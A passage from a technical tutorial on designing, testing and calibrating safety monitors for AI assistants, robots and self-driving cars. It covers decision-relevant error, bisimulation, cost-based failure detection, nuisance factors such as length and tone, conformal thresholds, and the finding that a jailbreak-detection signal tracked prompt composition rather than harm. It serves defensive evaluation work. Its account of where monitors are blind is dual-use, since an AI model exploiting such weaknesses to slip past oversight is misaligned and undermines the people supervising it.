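According to the second proposition, total error can be a very poor guide to a model's return. Let $C^\dagger$ be the gap between the best possible return and the return of the best fixed sequence of moves, chosen without looking at the state. For any $C < C^\dagger$, there are a task and two models with almost equal total error whose returns differ by more than $C$. The proof adds so much noise to the relevant numbers in one model that the planner's moves no longer depend on the true state. It then adds noise to the other model's distractors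 until the total errors match, which by the first proposition does not lower that model's return.

According to the third, errors too small to change the planner's input have no effect. This planner rounds coordinates to whole cells, so any prediction that rounds to the correct cell leads to the same move. Success stayed at 97% while the relevant noise was at most a tenth of a cell, then fell to 85% at a fifth of a cell and 37% at about a third.

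The near-perfect correlation among the noise models is largely due to the experiment's design. Their planner uses only the six relevant numbers, so errors elsewhere could not have affected it. Wang, Fan and Huang acknowledge that decisions depend on decision-relevant state by definition. The experiment adds a measure of how misleading total error can be when nothing else differs.

### Where relevance weights fail

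Neither measure identified the better planners among the seven trained networks, which are a harder test. Both measures had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so larger errors went with somewhat better planning. The network trained to predict only the six relevant numbers had the lowest decision-relevant error, 0.011, but reached the goal just 4% of the time because its imagined sequences drifted away from its training data. The exact correlation means little because there were only seven networks, trained on different amounts of data.

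Averages can also hide a single decisive error. In a separate case study, a network trained on random moves had few training examples of the agent picking up the key. When the agent picked it up, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying the key", and any value below 0.5 means the door stays shut. Its average error was small for every predicted number, but it never reached the goal. Training that gave extra weight to the pickup and the door produced the best of the seven networks, with 79% success. A safety monitor has the same problem with overdoses, which are too rare to noticeably change an average.

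Which errors matter also depends on the task. Wang, Fan and Huang compared a model with noise on the fixed colour and a model with noise on the flipping switch. Their total errors were 0.310 and 0.333, and in the original task the agent succeeded 97% of the time with either model. In a second version of the grid, the colour determined which of two cells was the goal, and the other cell became a hazard. With the noisy-colour model, success fell to 82% and the agent walked into the hazard in 35 of 240 episodes, even though that model had the lower total error. Similarly, weights chosen for a medication assistant that only gives advice would be wrong once it starts ordering medicines.

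In a comparison of 24 noise models, a yes-or-no mark for whether each number matters worked as well as graded weights, with a correlation of −0.99 for both. An engineer could make these marks from a factor table without calculating any values.

Wang, Fan and Huang tried to estimate from data which numbers in the state matter to the decision, but this did not work. They trained a network to estimate the value of each state and weighted each number by how much altering it changed the network's output. These weights put 39% to 42% of the total on distractors, and among the six relevant numbers, their correlation with the true weights was only 0.09. Decision-relevant error computed with them predicted success no better than total error did. Estimation may be easier in other tasks, because the reward was rare in this one and many of the altered states were unlike the training data.

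Leaving three of the six relevant numbers unmarked did not change the correlation of −0.98, but marking the irrelevant colour weakened it to −0.45. The omissions had no effect because the noise models corrupted all six relevant numbers together, so any one of them could stand in for the rest. Wang, Fan and Huang warn that wrong marks would do more harm with a trained network. The result therefore does not contradict the advice to keep unlisted factors in a safety monitor, since a monitor that omits the dose cannot recover it from the patient's weight.

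The weights also measure only changes in the value of the best action, not the harm from choosing the wrong one. Suppose one patient is allergic to drug A and would be cured by drug B, while another is allergic to drug B and would be cured by drug A. The optimal value is the same for both patients, so the allergy gets a weight of zero, even though confusing the two patients could be fatal. The second grid task avoids this problem only because its two possible goals were at different distances from the door. DeGroot's formula handles the drug example correctly, because if the two allergies are equally likely, either drug carries a 50% chance of harm, and a test would remove that risk.

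### States that count as the same

Wang, Fan and Huang measure relevance after a model is trained, but a designer can also build it into the training. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces a line of models that predict rewards and values instead of reconstructing what they observe. The line runs from the Predictron, which learned its own internal rewards and values for planning, to MuZero, which combined learned dynamics with a search over possible moves.

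The principle behind such models is value equivalence. For a chosen set of value functions $v$, a model with predicted reward $\hat r$ and predicted next state $\hat s'$ only has to satisfy

$$\hat r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(\hat s')] = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]$$

for every relevant action, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The predicted state may be wrong in any respect that leaves these values unchanged. In the gridworld, the squared error in predicted optimal value had the same correlation of −0.98 with success as decision-relevant error, but calculating it requires the exact value function, which is rarely available outside small problems.

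Bisimulation applies a similar test to pairs of states. Two states count as equal if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to states that also count as equal. A graded version measures how far two states $s$ and $u$ are from this ideal:

$$d(s,u) = \max_a\Big(|r(s,a) - r(u,a)| + \gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\,P(\cdot \mid u,a)\big)\Big)$$

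$W_d$ is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution of next states into the other. Two patients who differ only in eye colour have distance zero. The patients with different allergies are far apart because drug A cures one and harms the other, even though their best outcomes are equal. For a monitor that judges a proposed action, bisimulation is therefore a safer rule than comparing optimal values.

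### Mispredictions that endanger a car

Weighting uncertainty by its effect on decisions applies directly to monitoring self-driving cars, whose predictions of where other vehicles will go are often wrong in harmless ways. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that is predicted to stay in its lane. The misprediction is dangerous if that car turns into the self-driving car's path, but puts nobody at risk if it turns away, even though the prediction was equally wrong.

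Their detector compares costs instead of positions. The planning software already samples $M$ possible paths for each nearby vehicle and calculates a cost for each path, based on distance, time to collision and similar factors. A moment later, the detector calculates the cost of what happened. It raises an alarm if that cost is at least as high as all but $n$ of the predicted costs. An expected danger causes no alarm because the predicted costs were also high.

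If a failure means that the actual cost lies in the top share $p$ of the predicted distribution, the false alarm rate is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i}$$

For example, with $p = 5\%$ and $n = 0$, 59 samples bring the bound below 5%. The matching bound on the miss rate is one minus this bound, so the theory can guarantee few false alarms or few misses, but not both.

Farid and colleagues labelled 2,568 stretches of simulated driving by eye and found a dangerous misprediction in 3.5% of them. Their cost-based detector had an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.693 for an improbability detector, which raised an alarm whenever a vehicle's path was improbable under the prediction. At the best threshold for each, the cost-based detector had a false alarm rate of 8.4% and missed 7.9% of the failures, while the improbability detector had a false alarm rate of 45.9% and missed 24.5%.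 At those rates, about 28% of the cost-based detector's alarms would be real, compared with about 6% of the improbability detector's. On separate recordings of human drivers with no collisions, the cost-based detector flagged 5% to 6% of the cases and the improbability detector flagged 58.5%.

Two older tests that also track costs reached 0.932 and 0.912, so most of the advantage comes from monitoring cost rather than from this particular detector. The guarantee depends on the definition of failure. When Farid and colleagues set the detector to miss fewer than 5% of failures, it missed 13.9%, because the data's labellers counted failures outside the top 5% of predicted costs.

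### Robots with two good routes

A robot's actions, like the traffic around it, can vary harmlessly. Suppose a robot has to pass a box, and half of its sampled plans go one metre to the left and half one metre to the right. The plans have an entropy of 1 bit, the same as if half were safe and half led to a collision. Averaging them would give a plan that runs into the box. If the monitor instead calculates the expected loss of each sampled plan, it gets zero for both routes.

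STAC, the part of the robot monitor Sentinel that checks action consistency, uses only the robot's actions. A robot policy typically plans several moves ahead, then plans again before finishing them. STAC compares the distributions of actions that successive plans give for the same moments. A robot that stays evenly split between going left and going right can pass this test. But when it settles on the left, the distribution changes, and STAC's score may rise although nothing is wrong. Sentinel pairs STAC with a vision-language model that judges the robot's progress, partly because a robot can fail even when its actions are consistent.

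Another approach uses the uncertainty of a world model, for example the disagreement among an ensemble that predicts the state after the next action. If the predictions differ about how a curtain will move, the total disagreement is high but the robot is safe. It makes more sense to score each prediction for harm and compare the scores. As with the panel of judges, the monitor also needs to check how high the scores are, because all the models may predict that a glass will fall.

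A third option is to learn what failure looks like. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on camera images from successful and failed runs, then trains a second network to predict how the detector's internal features will change after a proposed action. The monitor raises an alarm if either the current image or the predicted outcome looks risky. The paper's main score averages the share of successful runs without an alarm and a term that rewards early alarms on failed runs. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, as does one that always raises an alarm immediately.

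| Test | STAC | Best other existing monitor | ReAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, $\pi_0$ policy | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Simulation, $\pi_{0.5}$ policy | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Simulation, Fast-WAM policy | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real robot folding cloth | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Real robot stacking plates | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Real robot picking up cubes | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

STAC did little better than a monitor that never raises an alarm. The published scores imply that, with the $\pi_0$ policy, STAC flagged about 94% of failed runs but also nearly 80% of successful ones, while ReAP flagged just over 75% of failed runs and about 5% of successful ones. The comparison does not separate false alarms caused by harmless choices from those caused by badly set thresholds. It also tests STAC without the rest of Sentinel.

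Liu and colleagues tested whether the proposed action matters by giving the second network an action from another run of the same task. Its score fell from 0.68 to 0.62. Replacing the learned failure features with general-purpose image features lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.64, which suggests that choosing what to predict helps only moderately.

ReAP needs recordings of failures, but *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear probe only on successful runs. The probe uses the robot policy's activations to estimate what fraction of the task remains. The monitor compares this estimate with the fraction that normally remains at that time and raises an alarm if the robot is too far behind. A robot stays on schedule whichever side of the box it passes, so the choice of side should not affect the score.

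In 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, the progress probe had an AUROC of 0.91 and caught 64% of failures by the end of the run at a 5% false alarm rate. A classifier trained on both failures and successes had an AUROC of 0.93, while STAC, which uses only the policy's actions, had 0.48. A measure from the FIPER monitor also uses only actions but had an AUROC of 0.79, so variation in actions can be informative if the monitor measures it well.

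The evidence from real robots is thinner, with 20 runs for each of six tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the probe had an overall AUROC of 0.78 for recognising failed moments, the highest of all the monitors they tested. But the ranking depends on how one combines the tasks, because the probe's plain average across the six tasks is 0.72, below the 0.76 for a monitor that looks for unusual activations.

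### Reward, safety and the choice of loss

On one of the six tasks, pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling, the progress probe had an AUROC of 0.26. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spills can happen by chance during normal movements and take up little of the image, so the activations may barely change. A robot that spills some beans may also stay on schedule. The probe reached 0.84 on this task when trained on other tasks, so the low figure may partly be noise.

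A fact can nevertheless matter for safety without affecting task progress. Suppose a robot earns a reward for placing a cup on a table, and a child's hand may be in its path. If touching the hand changes neither the reward nor the time taken, bisimulation treats the states with and without the hand as equivalent. A monitor that reads only this merged state cannot detect the hand. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that models built to preserve reward and value may leave out safety-relevant facts, because the rewards and tasks used in training largely determine what they keep.

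Designers should include harm in the loss before deciding which differences to discard. They should require the model to predict reward and harm separately and to treat two states as equal only if both predictions match. If the model instead predicts a single score, such as the reward minus ten times the harm, an action that earns 10 and causes 1 unit of harm scores zero, the same as doing nothing, and the model may merge their outcomes. Separate predictions also let the monitor read the harm prediction on its own.

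Even when the loss includes harm, someone has to decide how bad each kind of harm is. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* acknowledges that the right loss can be hard to know in practice. The choice affects how often alarms go off. If a check has a loss of 2 and an overdose a loss of 100, an alarm is justified once the chance of harm exceeds 2%. If the overdose has a loss of 10,000, the threshold is 0.02%. An operator who is unsure can calculate the decision for several plausible losses and focus discussion on the cases where the decisions differ.

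The same paper mentions an alternative that needs no probabilities, which is to choose the action with the least bad worst case. For drugs A, B and C, the worst case is zero whichever the assistant names, so there is no reason to check. For drug D, the worst case is 10 for the smaller dose, 100 for the larger one and 2 for asking, so the assistant would always ask. Because the rule ignores the assistant's confidence, it would catch the overdose that the assistant repeats with complete confidence. It would also send nearly every dose to a pharmacist, so it is a poor rule when a person has to do each check but a reasonable one when the check is an automatic lookup in a dosing table.

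## Testing the monitor and setting its threshold

In the test data, a monitor's score may rise with danger only because some other factor also rises with danger. A crossed test can reveal this by including every combination of values of the relevant factor and the nuisance factors, so that each factor varies independently of the others.

For the medication assistant, we could write four versions of each case, pairing a right or wrong dose with a calm or anxious message from the patient. The table shows the average scores of two invented monitors, X and Y.

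| Version | Monitor X | Monitor Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right dose, calm message | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Right dose, anxious message | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Wrong dose, calm message | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Wrong dose, anxious message | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Each right-dose version is a matched control, a harmless case that differs from its dangerous counterpart only in the relevant factor. The effect of the dose is the average difference between wrong and right doses over the two tones:

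$$\frac{1}{2}\big[(s_{\text{wrong, calm}} - s_{\text{right, calm}}) + (s_{\text{wrong, anxious}} - s_{\text{right, anxious}})\big]$$

The dose effect, averaged over calm and anxious messages, is 0.30 for both monitors. The effect of an anxious tone, calculated the same way, is 0.40 for X and −0.30 for Y. The interaction is the dose effect in anxious messages minus the dose effect in calm ones. It is zero for X and −0.60 for Y, because Y does not respond to the dose when the patient is anxious.

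Both monitors have an AUROC of 0.75 on the four versions, although X tends to raise false alarms about anxious patients and Y misses their overdoses. The AUROC also depends on how the tester combines the versions. If every overdose in the test set came with an anxious message and every right dose with a calm one, X would have an AUROC of 1, and swapping the tones would lower it to 0.

*SameFact* (2026) applies these formulas to 300 pairs of safe and unsafe situations to test whether an AI agent's caution depends on the facts or on how the choice is presented. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends changing only one fact per pair and running each version in a fresh conversation. Changing only one fact is hard, and some of the study's own pilot cases changed two things at once.

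A tester should also write several wordings of each version. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) varied the structure and framing of safety judges' instructions. These two factors changed the share of replies judged harmful by 2 to 3 percentage points, while rewording the instructions within one condition changed it by 10.8 points on average. With only one wording per version, a tester could have mistaken an effect of wording for an effect of framing.

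### Results by type of case

The results should list false alarms for each type of harmless case and misses for each type of danger. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* does this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares a linear probe that averages over all tokens, an attention probe that learns which tokens to weight, and the researchers' chosen probe, which uses the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens.

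| | Linear | Attention | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% |
| Misses: short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Misses: long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% |
| Misses: attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% |

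The attention probe raised no false alarms on long prompts, but it missed 88% of the attacks in them. This failure is barely visible in the study's summary figure, a weighted error rate of 3.5% for the attention probe and 2.6% for the selected probe.

A pooled AUROC hides such failures in the same way. If a share $w_k$ of the harmless test cases is of type $k$, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_k w_k\,\text{AUROC}_k$$

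so a type that makes up 5% of the harmless cases can lower the total by at most 0.05, even if the monitor ranks every one of them above every dangerous case.

### Entropy trends across layers

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) tested a jailbreak signal that shows why the choice of harmless cases matters. They projected a model's internal state at intermediate layers onto its vocabulary, which gives a rough prediction of the next token before the model has finished processing, and calculated the entropy of this prediction at every token of the prompt. The score that performed best on two of the three models, monotonicity, is the share of token-to-token steps at which the entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts (down for Llama and Qwen, up for Gemma).

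The harmful prompts came from three collections, and the ordinary benign prompts from UltraChat and the benign part of WildJailbreak. The researchers then replaced the ordinary benign prompts with benign prompts from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests in topic and phrasing. The table gives the average AUROC at a layer about two thirds of the way through each model. The last row applies the formula for pooling to a test set in which 5% of the benign prompts come from JailbreakBench.

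| Benign prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |
| 95% ordinary, 5% JailbreakBench | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.743 |

The score did worse than chance against the JailbreakBench prompts on all three models. A tester who saw only the last row would have had no reason to suspect this.

Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is composed rather than whether it is harmful. They describe the drop as a diagnostic result, because most real users send routine requests. That is reasonable for the overall false alarm rate, but the false alarms would affect people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. One of the benign prompts, for example, is a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste.

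They attribute the fall to overlap between the benign and harmful prompts. Overlap can explain a fall to 0.5 but not below it. With Llama and the harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, the AUROC was 0.09, so the benign prompts nearly always scored higher. Mislabelled prompts can't easily explain that either, although some labels are debatable, such as the label for a request to write an email asking for someone's login details. A reversal this strong suggests a nuisance factor that correlates positively with danger in one comparison and negatively in the other, as tone does for monitor X.

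On Llama, the highest entropy at any token in the first layer separated harmful from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.930, before the model had done much processing. A difference in prompt length could produce this result, because a maximum tends to grow with the number of tokens. Nikolenko and colleagues leave a comparison with length, topic and word choice to future work.

### Controlling for length, topic and difficulty

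Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, so an uncertainty score can predict errors just by tracking length. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested uncertainty scores on three reasoning models and four question sets. Token count alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.686, slightly better than semantic entropy at 0.678. To control for length, the researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by token count and averaged the bins' AUROCs, weighted by bin size. The AUROC for token count fell to 0.524. TokUR, a score based on small random changes to the model's weights, fell from 0.696 to 0.602, while semantic entropy fell by only 0.018.

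Binned answers may still differ in other ways, so Braun and colleagues also changed length alone. For 24 simple questions, such as what colour snow is, they made Gemma 4 count "1, 2, 3" for up to 20,000 tokens before repeating its original answer. Although the answer never changed, scores that add up uncertainty over tokens rose as the model counted for longer, and most scores that average over tokens fell.

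Removing the effect of length can also remove useful information. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in a model's solutions to maths problems. The count predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after a statistical correction for length. In open-ended maths, harder problems lead to longer solutions, so the correction also removed some of the effect of difficulty. An engineer should report the score with and without the correction. A monitor may use length as evidence, but only if length still predicts errors in deployment. In Althoubi's tests, length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

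The grading can introduce the same bias. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that the grader's mistakes systematically distort the AUROC when they and the score depend on a common factor. Suppose half of the answers are long and half are short, and 80% of each are correct. Using length as the uncertainty score then gives an AUROC of 0.5. If the grader rejects a quarter of the correct long answers, the AUROC rises to 0.62. Random grading errors would instead pull a good score's AUROC towards 0.5.

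Santilli and colleagues compared seven automatic graders with human judgments of 450 answers. Graders that measure word overlap were often biased by answer length, and under several of them length alone looked competitive with real uncertainty scores. Length ranked last when language models did the grading. Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as graders, after checking them against human judgments on the task at hand.

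Testers can control for topic by comparing dangerous and harmless cases on the same subject, such as wrong and right doses of the same drug. Wang and colleagues instead controlled for phrasing by changing the subject of harmful requests but keeping their grammar. It also helps to check whether a simple classifier can identify a case's dataset from its text. In a phishing test in *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), such a classifier identified the source of an email with 97.7% accuracy. A phishing detector could therefore score well partly by recognising which dataset an email came from.

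The easiest way to control for difficulty is to sample several answers to the same question and compare the wrong ones with the right ones. If the monitor is meant to detect something other than errors, the tester can check whether wrong but otherwise harmless answers raise its score. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports this check for a monitor meant to detect when a misleading cue had changed a model's answer. On questions without a cue, the monitor barely separated wrong answers from right ones (AUROC 0.51 to 0.61), so it was not simply detecting hard questions.

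### Setting the threshold on harmless cases

Conformal calibration chooses a threshold that keeps false alarms below a set rate. It works with any score and needs only harmless cases.

1. Freeze the monitor, including its prompts and any averaging over several runs.
2. Collect $n$ harmless cases that played no part in building the monitor, and score them.
3. Score the new case and count the calibration cases that score at least as high. Call this number $c$.
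4. Calculate $p = (1 + c)/(n + 1)$.
5. Raise an alarm if $p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false alarm rate.

With 999 calibration cases and a 1% limit, the monitor raises an alarm when $c$ is at most 9, meaning the new case scores above the tenth-highest calibration case. The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and a new harmless case are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The new case is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. Ties can only make false alarms rarer. The number $p$ is not the probability that the case is harmless.

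With $n$ harmless cases, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, so a 1% limit needs at least 99 of them. In one test with a 1% limit, *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that plan machine maintenance, had only 50 calibration engines, so its threshold was infinite and it never intervened.

The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. Gao asks for 95% confidence that the threshold in use respects the limit. This takes at least

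$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

independent harmless cases, which is 59 for a limit of 5% and 299 for 1%. The 0.09% limit at which half of the medication monitor's alarms would be real takes 1,111 harmless cases for the average guarantee and 3,328 for 95% confidence.

Limiting false alarms can greatly increase misses if the score takes only a few values. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that each email was phishing, it gave only 11 different numbers. A threshold tuned on ordinary validation data for a 1% false-alarm rate produced a rate of 4.0%. Conformal calibration reduced this to 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, detection fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Averaging three randomly sampled runs increased the number of different GPT-4o scores from 10 to 105 and brought detection up to 73.2%, with false alarms still within the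 1% limit.

The operator must also decide what counts as one case, such as a single step or a whole task. If an agent takes ten steps per task and each step has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will raise at least one. Gao therefore calibrates on the highest score in each task.

Exchangeability often fails in practice. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that a robot's successive measurements are correlated, and that wear, sensor drift and new conditions shift the data. In Gao's test of hijacked agents, a threshold set for 10% false alarms produced 18.7%, a rate that would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time. If the distribution of harmless cases shifts by a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ (the largest change in the probability of any event), the false alarm rate can rise to $\alpha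 + \varepsilon$.

Operators can apply the same method to dangerous cases to limit misses, as *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) does with flights that became unsafe. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a procedure that checks both error rates. If no threshold meets both limits, the procedure returns none, which tells operators that the score itself has to improve.

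### When the mix of traffic changes

A monitor can meet its overall limit while most false alarms fall on one kind of harmless case. Suppose 80% of the medication assistant's harmless questions have a single right answer and 20% have several. With one threshold, the false alarm rates are 1% and 21%, so the overall rate is

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 21\% = 5\%$$

On 100,000 harmless questions, the monitor raises 800 false alarms in the single-answer group and 4,200 in the multi-answer group. The multi-answer group is smaller but accounts for 84% of the false alarms.

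Suppose the hospital opens a clinic for conditions with many treatments, and the mix becomes half and half. The rate rises to 11%, although no question has become riskier and the monitor has not changed. The calibration is valid only for the old mix. The shift has a total variation distance of 0.3, so the general bound on the rate is 35%.

Setting a separate threshold for each group prevents this. The operator calibrates each threshold on that group's harmless cases, and if both groups have a false-alarm rate of 5%, the overall rate stays at 5% for any mix. To see the effect on misses, assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width and that dangerous cases score on average two standard deviations higher than harmless ones in the same group.

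| | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, single-answer | 1% | 5% |
| False alarms, multi-answer | 21% | 5% |
| Dangers caught, single-answer | 37% | 64% |
| Dangers caught, multi-answer | 88% | 64% |

If dangerous cases follow the original 80/20 mix, separate thresholds raise overall detection from 47% to 64%. But if 80% of the dangerous cases are multi-answer questions, separate thresholds lower it from 78% to 64%. The operator could then deliberately allow more false alarms on multi-answer questions. The Gemini study similarly weights false alarms on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily as those on harmless security questions, which are rarer.

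More groups require more data. At a 1% limit and 95% confidence, each group needs 299 harmless cases, so a random sample would need about 1,500 cases to include enough multi-answer questions. Twenty groups would need at least 5,980 harmless cases. Another of Gao's tests, with a web-browsing agent, had only 23 independent harmless tasks, too few to set a threshold for the whole test even at a 10% limit.

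Separate thresholds also require the monitor to classify each question as single-answer or multi-answer. In the example, the monitor has a 45% chance of raising a false alarm on a harmless multi-answer question placed in the single-answer group, and only a 12% chance of catching a dangerous single-answer case placed in the multi-answer group. Such mistakes could be common, since Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested predictors of ambiguity on a similar task and found them weak. If a better grouping of answers removes the difference in scores between the question groups, the operator doesn't need separate thresholds.

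### Signs that a monitor follows a nuisance factor

To notice these problems once the monitor is in use, reviewers need to record the group, length and verdict of each case they check, including a random sample of cases that raised no alarm.

| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| Alarms increase but confirmed dangers do not | Compare rates within each group. If they are steady, the mix has changed, so use separate thresholds. If one has risen, recalibrate on recent harmless cases from that group. |
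| One kind of harmless case causes most false alarms | Build matched controls for it and correct the score before changing the threshold. |
| Scores rise with length among harmless cases | Repeat the test within bins of similar length and check whether the score adds up over tokens. |
| Rewording a logged case turns the alarm on or off | Add the pair to the must-ignore edits and correct the rule for when answers count as the same. |
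| The alarm rate jumps after a change of model or prompt | Score fresh harmless cases with the new version and recalibrate before relying on it. |
| New kinds of task raise alarms whether or not they go wrong | Test on kinds of task left out of training, and send unfamiliar cases to an automatic check. |
| Missed dangers cluster in one group | Look for a nuisance factor that lowers its scores, and lower its threshold in the meantime. |

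The sign about new tasks matters most for monitors that flag anything unusual. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' robot simulations, three such monitors had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on familiar tasks but only 0.63 to 0.67 on tasks left out of their training.

Some of these signs can appear by chance when counts are small. In Gao's test, one monitor's false alarm rate was 14.3% on tasks in a simulated Slack workspace and 2.7% overall, but both figures were based on only two false alarms. A reviewer who sees a cluster that small should collect more harmless cases of that kind before changing anything.
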